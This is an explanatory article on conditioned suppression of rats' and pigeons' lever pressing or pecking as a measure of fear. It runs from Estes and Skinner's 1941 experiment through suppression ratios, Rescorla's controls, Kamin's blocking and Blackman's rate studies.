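# Conditioned suppression of ongoing behavior as a measure of fear

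## The 1941 experiment and its definition of fear

Conditioned suppression is a drop in an animal's ongoing rewarded behavior during a signal that has been followed by an unpleasant event in the past. In the usual laboratory version, a hungry rat presses a lever for food. Occasionally a tone sounds for one to several minutes and ends with a brief electric shock through the cage floor. After some repetitions, the rat presses less or stops during the tone, then resumes after the shock. Experimenters count presses with and without the tone and treat the size of the drop as a measure of how much the rat fears the tone.

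William K. Estes and B. F. Skinner introduced the method in their 1941 paper *Some Quantitative Properties of Anxiety*. Estes was Skinner's student at the University of Minnesota. Skinner was a behaviorist who thought psychology should explain what animals and people do from their circumstances and history, without appeal to private experience. Within a few years, the method became one of the most widely used techniques for studying conditioning in animals, according to *Remembering William K. Estes*, the Association for Psychological Science's collection of tributes by colleagues. Later researchers mostly wrote "fear" where Estes and Skinner had written "anxiety", and many called the learned reaction behind the drop in behavior a conditioned emotional response. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the drop measures fear. The method needs only a subject that is steadily doing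 something and an observer to count how often it does it, so in principle researchers can try it on pigeons, people, or an AI system working on a task.

German rockets cannot have inspired the 1941 experiment, although tributes to Estes say they did, because the flying bombs and rockets did not reach London until 1944. The tributes describe Londoners who heard a rocket approaching and stopped eating, walking or talking until it exploded, then carried on, which is a fair picture of what the rats did. Estes and Skinner counted lever presses, although the Association for Psychological Science says Estes measured freezing, which means immobility apart from breathing. The two measures differ because a rat that sniffs at the far wall has stopped pressing but is not freezing.

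A likelier origin is Skinner's own earlier work. In 1938 he gave a tone that has preceded a shock as an example of an emotional stimulus, though he admitted that he had no special experiments on emotion to report.

### Emotion as a change in the strength of behavior

People are anxious about things that have not happened yet, but a future event cannot affect an animal now. Estes and Skinner therefore explained anxiety by present and past events. They defined it as an emotional state that arises in response to a current stimulus when a disturbing stimulus has followed it in the past. For example, a dental patient stiffens at the sound of the drill because pain has followed that sound before.

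The definition was based on classical conditioning, the procedure that Ivan Pavlov had worked out on salivation. Pavlov took an event that already produced a reaction, such as an irritant on the tongue, which makes an animal salivate. He repeatedly presented a signal at a fixed time before that event, until the signal produced salivation by itself. The experimenter decides when the signal and the event occur, whatever the animal does. The psychologist Derek Blackman points out in *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior* that Pavlov used a simple measure, the number of drops of saliva, which started at zero on the first presentation of the signal.

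An experimenter can easily replace Pavlov's signal with a warning tone and the irritant with a shock, but finding something to count is harder. If anxiety were a particular reaction, like salivation, the experimenter could record it, but Skinner did not believe it was. He asked why anybody should class weeping over a bruised shin as emotional but not weeping over a cinder in the eye, when the tears are the same. Bodily signs such as sweating, blushing and a fast pulse did not help him much, because hard exercise or a cold wind can also cause them, and because nobody had matched each emotion with its own pattern of signs.

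Yet ordinary people tell anger from fear without much trouble, often without seeing the body. A reader can judge that the writer of a letter was angry. A man walking down a dark road knows that his companion is afraid because she starts at small noises, speaks only in a whisper, if at all, and keeps looking around her. Skinner thought the observer in such cases notices that many of the person's ordinary actions have become more or less likely at the same time. He took that shift to be the emotion, so far as a science of behavior had any use for the word. He called the likelihood of a response its strength, and he defined an emotion as a change in strength across a group of responses. A racing pulse or turning pale could accompany the emotion but did not define it.

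Skinner drew on an experiment by W. A. Bousfield and Muzafer Sherif, who let hungry chickens and guinea pigs begin to eat, fired a shot, and timed how long each animal took to start eating again. The shot presumably made the animals jump and altered their blood pressure, but Skinner was interested in the interrupted meal. He argued that the shot counted as an emotional stimulus because of its effect on eating, which has no special connection with loud noises. The 1941 experiment was very nearly the same, with a learned signal in place of the shot and lever pressing in place of the meal.

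An obvious objection to this view is that a rat may also stop eating because it is ill, tired, or full. Skinner agreed, and insisted that nobody can tell from a low rate of pressing alone what caused it. He distinguished hunger from fear by the operation that had produced the change. Feeding and fasting alter hunger, while a shock, or a tone previously paired with shock, alters fear. His definition of fear therefore includes both the drop in behavior and what has happened to the animal, which the experimenter knows from having arranged it.

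Skinner set a further condition for talking about an intermediate "state", such as hunger or fear, and the 1941 experiment does not obviously meet it. He thought such talk was useful when several different operations had the same effect, or when one operation changed several responses together. When one operation changes one response, the state adds nothing, and one can simply report that the operation lowers the response. Estes and Skinner took their figures from a single response, so by Skinner's standard a drop in lever pressing would not be enough to justify talk of anxiety. The term became more useful only because of a feature of the results, described below, that looks unplanned.

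### The lever and the tone

The subjects were 24 male rats, each of which learned to press a lever for food. Skinner called this kind of behavior operant. Nothing in the cage forces a rat to press the way a cinder in the eye forces the lid shut. The rat presses more often because food, the reinforcement, has followed its earlier presses. Since there is no triggering stimulus whose effect one could time or measure, Skinner judged the strength of an operant by its rate, or how often it occurs.

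A rat that received food for each press would soon be full, so Estes and Skinner rewarded only one press every four minutes. A rule that decides which responses earn a reward is called a schedule of reinforcement, and Blackman gives this one its modern name, a fixed-interval schedule of four minutes. The rat can earn at most fifteen rewards in an hour, but it keeps pressing between them. The experimenter therefore gets a long run of behavior at a fairly even pace and can see at once when something disturbs it.

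Skinner and his colleague W. T. Heron had already used the same four-minute schedule in this way. They gave rats caffeine and found that the average rate of pressing went up. Because the drug might have been making the rats hungrier, they then began weighing what each rat ate after the session, and found that the amount eaten and the number of presses rose and fell together. They concluded that hunger probably accounted for some of the effect but not all of it. Nearly anything that changes the animal can shift a steady baseline, so a shift may not be due to the change being studied.

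A pen records such a session as a line on paper that moves at constant speed. Each press moves the pen up by a small fixed amount, so the line is steep when the animal presses quickly and flat when it pauses. Suppression appears as a flat stretch in the rising line.

Once the rat's pressing had become steady, Estes and Skinner began to sound a tone that always ended with a shock through the grid floor. The tone lasted three minutes at first and five minutes in later parts of the experiment. The experimenters timed the tone and shock by the clock, regardless of what the rat did, so pressing did not cause the shock and the rat could not escape or prevent it. Pressing still produced food during the tone, on the same schedule as before.

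The drop in pressing is interesting because the shock came regardless of whether the rat pressed. If the shock had come only when the rat pressed, the drop would have been ordinary punishment, and if stopping had prevented the shock, the rat would have had a reason to stop. Instead, a rat that stopped pressing during the tone still got the shock and risked getting its food later. However, a shock must sometimes have come just after a press by accident, which later theorists treated as significant.

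The tone also had to be long enough to reveal a drop in the rate of pressing, which can be detected only by counting presses over time. Pavlov could use short signals because salivation appears quickly and is easy to collect. Skinner later made the need for a longer signal part of his account of anxiety, writing that anxiety can be observed only when the signal comes far enough ahead of the aversive event for behavior to change.

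Estes and Skinner also divided the rats by hunger. One group was very hungry and pressed the lever at a good rate. The other had eaten enough to have little interest in it.

### What happened to the pressing

At first, nothing happened. Neither the tone nor the shock noticeably disturbed the hungry rats when they first met them. In the first hour of tones the ratio of pressing during the tone to pressing in a comparable control period was 1.2 to 1.0, so the rats were if anything slightly busier while the tone was on. Then the figure fell, and by the eighth hour it was 0.3 to 1.0. For every ten presses that a rat would normally have made in those minutes, it now made three. (On the scale that most later work uses, where 0.5 means no effect and 0 means a complete stop, that comes to about 0.23.)

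Blackman describes the final rate as about one-third of normal, based on a control figure from the same part of the session when no tone was sounding. This comparison is sensible because rats' rate of pressing changes over the course of an hour. Comparing the tone with, say, the first few minutes of the session would have mixed the effect of the tone with that ordinary change.

The starting value of 1.2 is almost as important as the final 0.3. If the rats had stopped pressing because the tone was loud, strange or hard to ignore, they should have stopped most when it was new. The effect it had in the eighth hour must have developed over the course of the pairings. The shock's role is also odd, because the shock was at first too weak to disrupt pressing, yet after some hours its signal disrupted pressing for minutes before the shock arrived. So the rats cannot have been transferring to the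 tone a disruption that the shock had produced from the beginning, as Pavlov's animals transferred salivation.

After the shock, the hungry rats pressed faster than normal for a while and made up some of the presses they had missed. Estes and Skinner called this compensatory. It fit Skinner's idea at the time that an animal has a kind of reserve of responses, which an emotional disturbance can hold back without using up. A simpler explanation may work as well. On a four-minute schedule, if a three-minute tone starts at a random point in the interval, a rat that stops pressing during the tone will find food already due when it ends about three times in four. After a five-minute tone, food is always due. The first press or so after the shock was therefore unusually likely to produce food, and this alone might have sent the rats quickly back to the lever.

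Estes and Skinner next let the tone go on without the shock. In Pavlov's work, a learned reaction weakens when the signal keeps coming without the event that used to follow it. This is called extinction, as is the decline of lever pressing when food stops coming. The suppression also weakened. With the tone still sounding, the rats returned to their normal rate of pressing after 8.6 minutes in one case and 9.1 in the other. The tone had lasted only three or five minutes in training, so the suppression continued for several minutes after the shock was due.

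Those nine minutes must reflect both the fading of whatever held the rat back and its growing incentive to press for food, although the experiment's account roughly treats them as the time a fear takes to fade. On a four-minute schedule, a rat that has not pressed for eight minutes will get food on its next press, and it is getting hungrier as it waits. A count of presses cannot separate the two effects.

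The next day the tone suppressed pressing almost as much as it had before. Pavlov had also seen reactions die away in one session and return after a rest without any new pairing, and he called this spontaneous recovery. So the long tone had not erased what the rats had learned. This matters when suppression is used as a measure of fear, because an experimenter who tested these rats only at the end of the long tone would have concluded that they no longer feared it.

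### The rats that were too sated to press

The low-hunger rats went through the same training with the same tones and shocks. They had so little appetite for the food that they barely pressed the lever, which left almost no pressing for the tone to reduce. Their records looked alike with and without the tone. From the lever counts alone, an observer would have concluded that these rats had learned nothing about the tone.

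Estes and Skinner then made these rats hungrier. The rats began to press, and the tone suppressed their pressing at once, without the slow decline over several hours that the other group had shown.

The rats must have learned something about the tone and the shock in the earlier sessions, even though their lever pressing, the only behavior under observation, showed no sign of it at the time. They could hardly have learned a habit of breaking off from the lever when the tone came on, because they had not been at the lever. It is also unlikely that shocks had discouraged pressing by chance, since there had been few presses for a shock to follow. Hunger led the rats to press the lever, so there was pressing for the tone to interrupt, but it did not teach them to fear the tone.

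This is the best evidence in the experiment for speaking of a state, and it partly meets the condition that Skinner had set. If conditioned suppression were only a rule connecting a tone with a rate of pressing, there would have been nothing to find in a rat that did not press. The result makes better sense if training had already changed the rat and pressing later revealed the change. Skinner reasoned about hunger in the same way. A man who has not eaten for two days is presumably hungry even if something prevents him from eating, and a man can be angry without hitting anybody.

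The claim that the sated rats were in a state of anxiety has a stronger and a weaker reading. On the stronger reading, they were anxious every time the tone sounded but had no way of showing it on the lever. On the weaker reading, they had acquired a disposition to stop pressing at the tone if they were pressing, and little need have been going on in them when they weren't. The low-hunger result firmly supports the weaker reading but doesn't settle whether the stronger one is true. Choosing between them would require a second measure from the sated rats during the tone, such as their heart rate or posture.

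The result is also consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve emotion. The tone may have come to make the rats crouch. A sated rat can learn to crouch as well as a hungry one, and a crouching rat cannot easily press a lever, so crouching would reduce pressing as soon as there was any. The result from the low-hunger rats is evidence against the narrower idea that the animal has to learn something about pressing itself.

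An absence of suppression means little when the baseline rate of pressing is low. If a rat keeps pressing steadily through a tone, that is some evidence that the tone does not trouble it, but there is no such evidence if the rat was not pressing before the tone began.

### What was missing, and what the authors claimed

Estes and Skinner did not report how strong the shock was. Blackman infers that it was fairly mild, since it did not visibly disturb the rats' lever pressing when they first received it. That seems right, but the inference relies on the same behavior the experiment was studying. Without the figure, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or say how strong a shock it takes to reduce a rat's lever pressing by seventy percent.

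The lack of an unpaired control group is more serious. The comparison with tone-free periods controls for differences between rats and for drift within the hour, but it does not show that pairing the tone with shock caused the suppression. A rat that has been shocked several times in a cage may become jumpy there and stop what it is doing at any sudden sound, whether or not a shock has ever followed that sound. This jumpiness could grow as the shocks accumulated and wear off during a long tone without shock. Ruling it out requires a second group of rats that get the same number of tones and shocks, but at unrelated times. If those rats keep pressing the lever through the tone, the suppression in the first group can be attributed to the pairing.

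Many experimenters used a version of that control in which the signal and the shock never occurred together. As Blackman recounts, Robert Rescorla objected in 1967 that this does not give a clean baseline, because a rat in such a group can learn that no shock comes during the tone. Rescorla proposed delivering the signal and the shock independently, so that they would sometimes coincide by chance. None of this was under discussion in 1941, and Estes and Skinner's figures are compatible with learning about the tone but don't quite prove it. Because the first shocks did not affect the pressing, the steady fall from 1.2 to 0.3 makes it unlikely that jumpiness explains the whole effect, but the experiment does not show how much jumpiness contributed.

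Estes and Skinner claimed very little about feelings. They took the word "anxiety" from ordinary life and the clinic, used it to name an emotional state, and defined that state by what produces it and how it affects other behavior. Neither part of the definition depends on whether a rat feels anything during the tone. Their results are compatible with the rats feeling dread or feeling nothing. Much of the research on fear later met the objection that reactions to a threat are not the same as felt fear, but this does not contradict anything Estes and Skinner measured.

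Skinner became stricter about this with time. By the 1950s he was arguing that anxiety is not a cause of anything. He held that a man does not neglect his business because of anxiety, and that calling the neglect anxious only describes what kind of neglect it is and what sort of circumstances brought it on. In his view, someone who wants to help should change those circumstances. His position is consistent, and the low-hunger rats do not refute it, since he could describe them by their history and by what they would do if they were hungrier. Others who took up the procedure were less careful to avoid the inner state. Blackman notes that Howard Hunt and Joseph Brady, writing in 1951, supposed that an internal state lay beneath the behavior and took suppression to reveal it.

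## The suppression ratio and experiments on the warning signal

Estes and Skinner reported their rats' pressing during the tone as a proportion of normal pressing. A proportion makes sense because some rats press much faster than others. A drop of thirty presses may be a complete stop for a slow rat but a slight dip for a fast one. Later researchers kept the proportion but disagreed on how to calculate it.

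### Two common formulas

Let A be the number of presses during the signal and B the number in a control period of the same length, usually the minutes just before the signal. One common ratio is r = A/B. It is 0 if the animal stops completely, 1 if the signal makes no difference, and above 1 if the animal speeds up. The other is s = A/(A+B), which is 0 for a complete stop, 0.5 for no effect, and above 0.5 for speeding up. Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by B gives the conversion:

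s = A/(A+B) = (A/B)/(A/B + 1) = r/(1 + r)

If a rat presses 40 times in the three minutes before the signal and 10 times during it, r is 10/40, or 0.25, and s is 10/50, or 0.20. The 1941 figure of 0.3 for the eighth hour becomes an s of 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, and the figure of 1.2 for the first hour becomes 0.55.

The second scale is easy to misread. A ratio of 0.25 means that pressing fell by two-thirds, even though 0.25 is halfway between 0 and 0.5. When pressing falls by half, the ratio is 0.33. The scale's advantage is that it cannot go above 1. A rat that presses twice before the signal and ten times during it scores 5 on the first scale, which could dominate a group's average, but only 0.83 on the second.

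Howard Hunt and Joseph Brady used a third version, (A − B)/B, in some of their studies, which equals r − 1. Some researchers also swap the letters, so that B stands for the presses during the signal. Blackman warns that the variety of formulas might cause confusion. Ratios in this report are A/(A+B) unless otherwise stated.

### Stronger shocks and louder signals

If the ratio measures fear, it should depend on how bad the feared event is. Zoltan Annau and Leon Kamin published an experiment on this in 1961. Annau (1960) had already described the work in detail in *The Effects of US Intensity on the Conditioned Emotional Response*, a master's thesis that Kamin supervised at McMaster University. ("US" is short for unconditioned stimulus, here the shock.) Forty rats pressed a lever for food, which became available at unpredictable times, every two and a half minutes on average. Four times in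 each two-hour session, a three-minute noise ended with a half-second shock. The five groups of eight rats differed only in the strength of the current. After ten days Annau stopped the shocks in all but the weakest-shock group and counted how many more noises each rat heard before it pressed normally through two in a row.

| Shock (milliamperes) | Median ratio, training days 6–10 | Median noises before recovery |
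|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.51 | not tested |
| 0.49 | 0.26 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 17.5 |
| 1.55 | 0.00 | 35 |
| 2.91 | 0.00 | 39 or more |

The ratio ranked the groups correctly as far as it could, but it cannot fall any further once a rat stops pressing. The three strongest shocks therefore look the same in the middle column, although the largest current was more than three times the smallest of the three. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, even though the ratio is at the bottom of its scale. The three groups differed once the shocks stopped, but with eight rats in each, the differences were not statistically significant. One rat in the 0.49 group shows more clearly that animals with the same suppression can differ. It had stopped pressing as completely as the rats on the strongest shocks, yet it recovered very quickly when the shocks ended.

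Fleshler and Hoffman ran into the same limit in 1961, when they tested how far suppression spreads from the training tone to tones of other pitches. While suppression was nearly complete, the ratio could not show which tones the animals treated as more like the original, but the differences appeared as suppression weakened. An experimenter who wants to compare two signals therefore needs a shock mild enough that the animals still do some pressing.

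A similar problem occurs at the other end of the scale. The weakest shock made the rats flinch, but its signal never reduced their pressing. Annau then gave some rats that had finished the experiment the same weak shock for every press during the noise. Most soon pressed much less. They evidently disliked the shock enough to give up some food to avoid it, so a ratio of 0.5 does not show that an animal is indifferent to what the signal predicts.

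Strong shocks also stopped some rats from pressing for whole sessions. A and B are then both zero, and the ratio is undefined. Five of the eight rats in the strongest-shock group had at least one such day. Annau scored those days as 0.00 because the same rats scored about 0.00 on the days around them. One rat's later behavior supports this choice. It did not press at all for the last eight days of training, and when it resumed pressing, it still stopped whenever the noise came on. The assigned score is still a judgment rather than a measurement, and it would be wrong for a rat that had stopped pressing because it was ill.

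Kamin and Schaub found in 1963 that a more intense signal produces more suppression, according to Blackman. Kamin reported a similar result in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, using noises of 50, 60 and 80 decibels. Rats learned faster with the louder noises, and after sixteen pairings the rats with the faintest noise were still pressing more than the others, even though that noise had predicted the shock just as reliably. The ratio therefore depends on how noticeable the signal is as well as on what it predicts, so a difference in ratio between a bright light and a soft tone may not show which the animal has more reason to fear.

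### The choice of a control group

Repeated shocks may make an animal jumpy about any sudden stimulus. Estes and Skinner had no control group to rule this out. Kremer (1968) cites a 1934 experiment in which goldfish received repeated shocks with no signal. Afterwards, a previously neutral stimulus produced much the same reaction as the shock.

Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, examined six control procedures then in use and found fault with all of them. Control animals that get only the signal differ from the conditioned animals in never having been shocked. If they get only the shocks, the signal is new to them at the test. The best of the six was the unpaired control, but it can teach the animals that the signal means safety.

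Suppose that shock makes rats so jumpy that any tone lowers their ratio to 0.4. Rats in the unpaired group might learn that the tone is safe and score 0.5, while rats that received the tone paired with shock score 0.1. The experimenter would then attribute a drop of 0.4 to the pairing, when the correct figure is 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1.

Comparing two signals in the same animal doesn't avoid the problem, because the signal without shock is itself unpaired. Researchers still use this comparison. *Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Regulates Instrumental Conditioned Punishment, but not Pavlovian Conditioned Fear* reports that rats suppressed their behavior much more during one signal than during another, and describes this as fear specific to the first. The result shows that the rats could tell the signals apart, but not how much of the difference was fear of one signal and how much was relief at the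 other.

Rescorla's alternative, which he called the truly random control, schedules signals and shocks independently, so the signal doesn't predict the shocks even though the two sometimes coincide. The control animals are otherwise treated like the experimental animals, with the same number of shocks and the same familiarity with the signal, and the experimenter doesn't have to know in advance which of these factors matter.

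One objection is that chance pairings of signal and shock may teach the animal to fear the signal. Rescorla replied that this is based on the assumption that learning depends on how often the two occur together. He thought it depended on whether shock was more likely with the signal than without it, and an experiment was needed to settle the disagreement.

### Shocks that the tone did not predict

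Rescorla published the experiment the next year in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (1968). He trained eighty rats to press a lever for food, then moved them to chambers with no lever, where they received tones and shocks for five days. ("CS" means conditioned stimulus, here the tone.) He divided the rats into ten groups. While the tone was on, the chance of a shock in any two minutes was 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or zero, depending on the group. The chance of a shock without the tone also varied between groups, but was never higher than the same group's chance with the tone. Rescorla then returned the rats to the lever and sounded the tone without shocks.

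In Blackman's summary, the groups shocked only during the tone had median ratios on the first test day of about 0 when the chance of shock was 0.4, 0.10 when it was 0.2, and 0.20 when it was 0.1. When shocks had been equally likely with and without the tone, the ratio stayed at about 0.5 at all three probabilities. The other groups fell in between. For any given chance of shock during the tone, rats suppressed less the more shocks they had also received without it.

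Rats with a 0.1 chance of shock during the tone and none otherwise received about six shocks during training. Rats with a 0.4 chance of shock whether or not the tone was on received about 120, about 24 of them during the tone. The second group therefore received four times as many shocks during the tone, yet the tone suppressed pressing only in the first group. The two groups pressed at similar rates when the tone was off, so the difference was not due to one group pressing less overall.

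This is strong evidence that the ratio reflects what the signal predicts and not how much an animal has been shocked. The rats also had no lever during training, so no shock could have followed a press by accident, which removes one of the doubts about the 1941 experiment.

Blackman describes suppression as proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, which is a little too exact. Rescorla concluded only that more shocks with the tone increased suppression and more shocks without it reduced suppression. A more precise relation is hard to establish because the suppression ratio cannot fall below zero. Once a 0.2 chance of shock has brought the ratio down to 0.10, doubling the chance cannot lower it by more than another 0.10.

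Rescorla was surprised that suppression was greatest when the tone came on and weakened as it continued, although a shock had been equally likely at every moment of the tone. He suggested that the rats' fear might have been constant while the attraction of the lever grew. Estes and Skinner's nine-minute recovery presents the same difficulty. The ratio averages over this change, so it partly depends on the food even in a very well-controlled experiment.

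### Blocking

Kamin asked what happens when an animal gets a new signal together with one that already predicts the shock. He described the experiments in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a paper he prepared for a 1967 symposium on punishment. The signals were a noise and a light, and every training trial ended with a shock. After training, Kamin turned on the light alone while the rats were pressing for food.

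| Training | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise alone 16 times, then both together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise alone 24 times | 0.44 |
| Both together 8 times, then noise alone 16 times | 0.25 |

After eight trials with both signals, rats almost stopped pressing when the light came on alone. In rats that had already learned that the noise preceded shock, the same eight trials had no visible effect on the response to the light. Those rats reacted to it no more than rats that had never met it before the test, and that small reaction was unlearned. The last group had the same trials as the second group in the opposite order and suppressed more, so the amount of training cannot explain the result. Kamin called the effect blocking and found it again when he swapped the light and the noise. He argued that the light was redundant because the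 rats could already predict the shock from the noise.

The rats' pressing showed that they noticed the light, although Kamin had first thought they might be too occupied with the noise. Among 153 rats that had already had sixteen trials with the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 the first time the light came on with it, so the light made them press a little more. If suppression were just a reaction to anything strange, they should have pressed less or continued not to press at all.

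The block was not quite as complete as the ratio of 0.45 suggests. In his longer report, Kamin gave blocked rats four further trials in which the light alone was followed by shock. They learned to suppress to the light faster than rats that had never had light and noise together, although the two groups had not differed on the first of these trials. The blocked rats had learned something about the light that a single test, which Kamin called a "relatively blunt measure" of conditioning, did not detect. So a lack of suppression doesn't prove that an animal has learned nothing, even when it is pressing steadily.

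### Measuring fear during avoidance training

In all these experiments the shock came whatever the animal did. In avoidance training, the animal can prevent the shock by acting in time, for example by crossing to the other half of a box when a buzzer sounds. An influential theory, which the review *Avoidance learning* attributes to Mowrer, held that animals cross because they fear the buzzer and crossing relieves the fear. If so, an animal that reliably avoids the shock should still fear the buzzer.

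Avoidance itself is a poor test of this because it is the thing to be explained. Kamin, Brimer and Black used suppression as a separate measure in a 1963 experiment, which Oleson and Cheer (2013) describe in *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*. Rats first learned to press a lever for food. Then, in a different box, they learned to avoid shock when a sound came on, for 1, 3, 9 or 27 trials. Finally, the experimenters played the sound while the rats were pressing the lever again. The sound disrupted pressing less in the rats with 27 trials than in those with less training, although avoidance remained strong.

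Oleson and Cheer take this as evidence that fear fades in a well-trained animal and that something else keeps avoidance going. They note that Richard Solomon, who trained dogs to avoid shock, had also seen them "learn to relax" when the signal came on. The review *Avoidance learning* describes a related experiment in which Solomon's dogs learned to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded. They then heard the buzzer many times without shock, which usually reduces fear, but they kept jumping.

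The 1963 result counts against Mowrer's theory only if suppression measures fear. It also has a simpler explanation. A rat that avoids successfully hears the sound repeatedly without being shocked, so the sound becomes a poorer predictor of shock, and Rescorla's results suggest that suppression should then weaken. The experiment does show that avoidance and suppression don't always go together, since an animal can act on a warning signal every time and yet be barely disturbed by it when busy with something else.

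### Prediction and fear

By the late 1960s the suppression ratio had become a very good instrument for studying classical conditioning. Kamin wrote of its "surprising quantitative sensitivity". Blackman recounts that Rescorla and Solomon thought it might be more sensitive than direct measures of reflexes such as salivation, and found this somewhat ironic. Yet Kamin treated suppression only as an index of an association between signal and shock, much as salivation to a metronome indicates an association with food. He added that his colleague H. M. Jenkins had found very similar results without shock, in pigeons working for food. If blocking also occurs without anything frightening, finding it in suppression is not evidence that suppression measures fear.

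Much of this evidence could be explained without fear, because a signal can also interrupt behavior by being informative. A commuter who isn't afraid of her station still stops reading when she hears it announced, and she would soon ignore announcements that played at random.

The shock-intensity experiment is harder to explain in this way. The noise predicted the shock perfectly in all five groups, and only the strength of the shock differed, so the ratio must reflect more than how certain the shock is, as we would expect if it measures fear. But a stronger shock is also more noticeable, and making the noise more noticeable increased suppression too. The ratio varies systematically with the learned prediction of shock, but experiments that vary only the signal and the shock cannot establish that fear causes the suppression.

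## Experiments on the behavior being interrupted

Other experimenters kept the signal and shock constant and changed what the animal was doing when the signal came on, or what it earned by doing it. These changes had a large effect on the suppression ratio. If the ratio measured only fear, they should have affected it only by altering the fear.

### What it costs to stop

An animal that stops pressing during a signal may miss some food. In 1958 Stein, Sidman and Brady varied the length of the signal from 30 seconds to 50 minutes, along with the time between signals. According to Blackman, the best guide to how much the rats suppressed was the share of the session that the signal took up, rather than either duration alone. The rats suppressed less when that share was larger.

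Stein and his colleagues noticed that the rats suppressed only as far as they could without missing more than about 10% of the available food. If a signal is on for one minute in twenty, a rat that stops pressing completely loses at most about 5% of its food, and the rats did stop completely in conditions like this. If the signal is on for half the session, a rat that stops could lose nearly half its food, and in such conditions the rats slowed down but kept pressing. The 10% figure came from looking over the results, so it describes these rats and was not predicted beforehand.

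Carlton and Didamo repeated the experiment in 1960 but adjusted session length so that the rats earned the same number of rewards in every condition. Suppression still weakened as the signal's share of the session grew, so the total food earned could not explain the effect. Carlton and Didamo suggested that the rats changed their pressing in ways that limited how far the rate of reward fell.

The results of both experiments have another possible explanation, because a signal that is on most of the time gives little information about when a shock will come. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, measure how informative a signal for food is by dividing the rate of food during the signal by the rate over the whole session. One can do the same for shock. If every shock comes during a signal that fills a twentieth of the session, shocks are twenty times as frequent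 during the signal as in the session overall. If the signal fills four-fifths of the session, they are only 1.25 times as frequent. As the signal fills more of the session, an animal that stops responding during it loses more reward, but the signal also becomes less informative. Either change could reduce suppression.

To isolate the effect of the food schedule, an experimenter has to change the food and leave the signal and shock alone. Lyon did this in 1963 with pigeons that pecked for food. Food became available once a minute on average in one part of the session and once every four minutes in another. The same warning signal came on in both parts, and it suppressed pecking more when food was less frequent. But the birds had also been pecking at different rates in the two parts, which might have caused the difference.

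Blackman (1968), in *Response Rate, Reinforcement Frequency, and Conditioned Suppression*, separated the effect of reward frequency from that of response rate. Six of his rats worked on two alternating schedules that rewarded only presses made at a certain pace. The rats pressed at about the same rate on both schedules, but one gave rewards more often. They again suppressed more when rewards were less frequent. Millenson and de Villiers later found that hunger also affects suppression.

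Nevin and Grace treat these results as cases of a general rule that behavior is harder to disrupt in a situation that has provided more reward. The rule also holds for pigeons that are fed before the session or that stop receiving food for pecking. In one study they describe, adults with intellectual disabilities did a sorting task, and the experimenters then turned on a television to disrupt it. The television disrupted sorting less in the condition that had included extra rewards. Presumably the television was not frightening, so this kind of resistance is not specific to fear. A low suppression ratio may therefore be partly due to the task having provided little reward.

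### How close the animal is to its reward

In 1964 Lyon reported that a pigeon's reaction to the signal could depend on how many pecks it had made since its last reward. His birds had to peck 150 times for each reward. When the signal came on just after a reward, they stopped completely. When it came on after more than 60 pecks, they kept pecking until they earned the food, then stopped for the rest of the signal. When it came on after 20 to 60 pecks, they sometimes stopped and sometimes kept pecking until they earned the food. An average ratio for such a bird would depend on when the experimenter turned the signal on.

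Blackman saw something similar in a rat that could earn food every 20 seconds. He timed a one-minute signal so that food became available 5, 25 and 45 seconds after it began. When the signal ended with a shock of 0.5 milliamperes, the rat pressed for 25 seconds, long enough to collect two rewards, and then stopped. With 1.6 milliamperes it pressed for 5 seconds and collected one. With a longer shock of 3.0 milliamperes it stopped at once, although food was five seconds away. This was one animal, but it consistently took a stronger shock to stop the rat when food was closer.

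Lyon and Millar found in 1969 that the timing of the signal alone could determine whether suppression occurred. Food became available every two minutes, and a 30-second signal began 30, 60 or 90 seconds after the previous reward. The animals' responding fell markedly when the signal came early in the interval but not at all when it came late.

The results are less consistent when the number of responses needed for a reward varies unpredictably. Lyon and Felton expected the signal to suppress pigeons' pecking more as the average requirement rose from 50 pecks to 100 and then 200, because food would come less often. The signal had little effect at any of these requirements. One explanation is that the next reward might always have been only a few pecks away. But on a similar schedule averaging 100 presses, three of Blackman's rats almost completely stopped pressing during the signal. Blackman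 did not know why the results differed, though he thought the pigeons' shocks might have been too weak to suppress any kind of behavior.

### Fast and slow pressing

Blackman paired those three rats with three others that could earn food equally often but did not have to press a certain number of times for it. The second three suppressed less. Schedules that give food based on the number of presses usually produce faster pressing, so the result suggested that fast behavior might be easier to suppress than slow behavior, even when both earn the same amount of food.

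He tested this directly in the 1968 study. Six rats alternated between two schedules that paid equally often, one of which required faster pressing than the other. A one-minute tone ending in a shock of 0.5 milliamperes came on during both. These are the figures for one rat, which earned about two rewards a minute on each schedule:

| | Fast schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Presses per minute without the tone (B) | 89 | 36 |
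| Presses per minute during the tone (A) | 5 | 22 |
| Ratio A/B | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Ratio A/(A+B) | 0.04 | 0.38 |

(Dividing 5 by 89 gives nearly 0.06, so Blackman may have averaged the ratios from separate tones. The difference is too small to matter here.)

The rat, tone, shock and amount of food were the same on both schedules, but judging by the ratios alone, the tone would seem to have terrified the rat on one schedule and bothered it only moderately on the other.

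Any sensible way of comparing A with B would show more suppression on the fast schedule, because the order of the two rates reversed. The rat normally pressed more than twice as often on the fast schedule as on the slow one, but during the tone it pressed less than a quarter as often. Dividing by a larger B can lower the ratio, but it cannot explain this reversal. If the rat had made ten presses a minute during the tone on both schedules, A/B would have been 10/89, or 0.11, on the fast schedule and 10/36, or 0.28, on the slow one, purely because of the arithmetic. Nor did the tone remove a fixed number of presses, since the rat lost 84 a minute on the fast schedule and 14 on the slow one. Blackman found such reversals in many of his conditions, though not in all.

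The study also included 36 rats that learned to fear a noise before their schedules differed. Blackman first paired the noise with shock and confirmed that it then completely stopped the rats from pressing a lever that delivered a reward for every press. He then divided them into nine groups with different combinations of pressing rate and reward frequency, and tracked the suppression as it wore off. Pressing rate and reward frequency both affected the suppression, in the same directions as in the other experiment.

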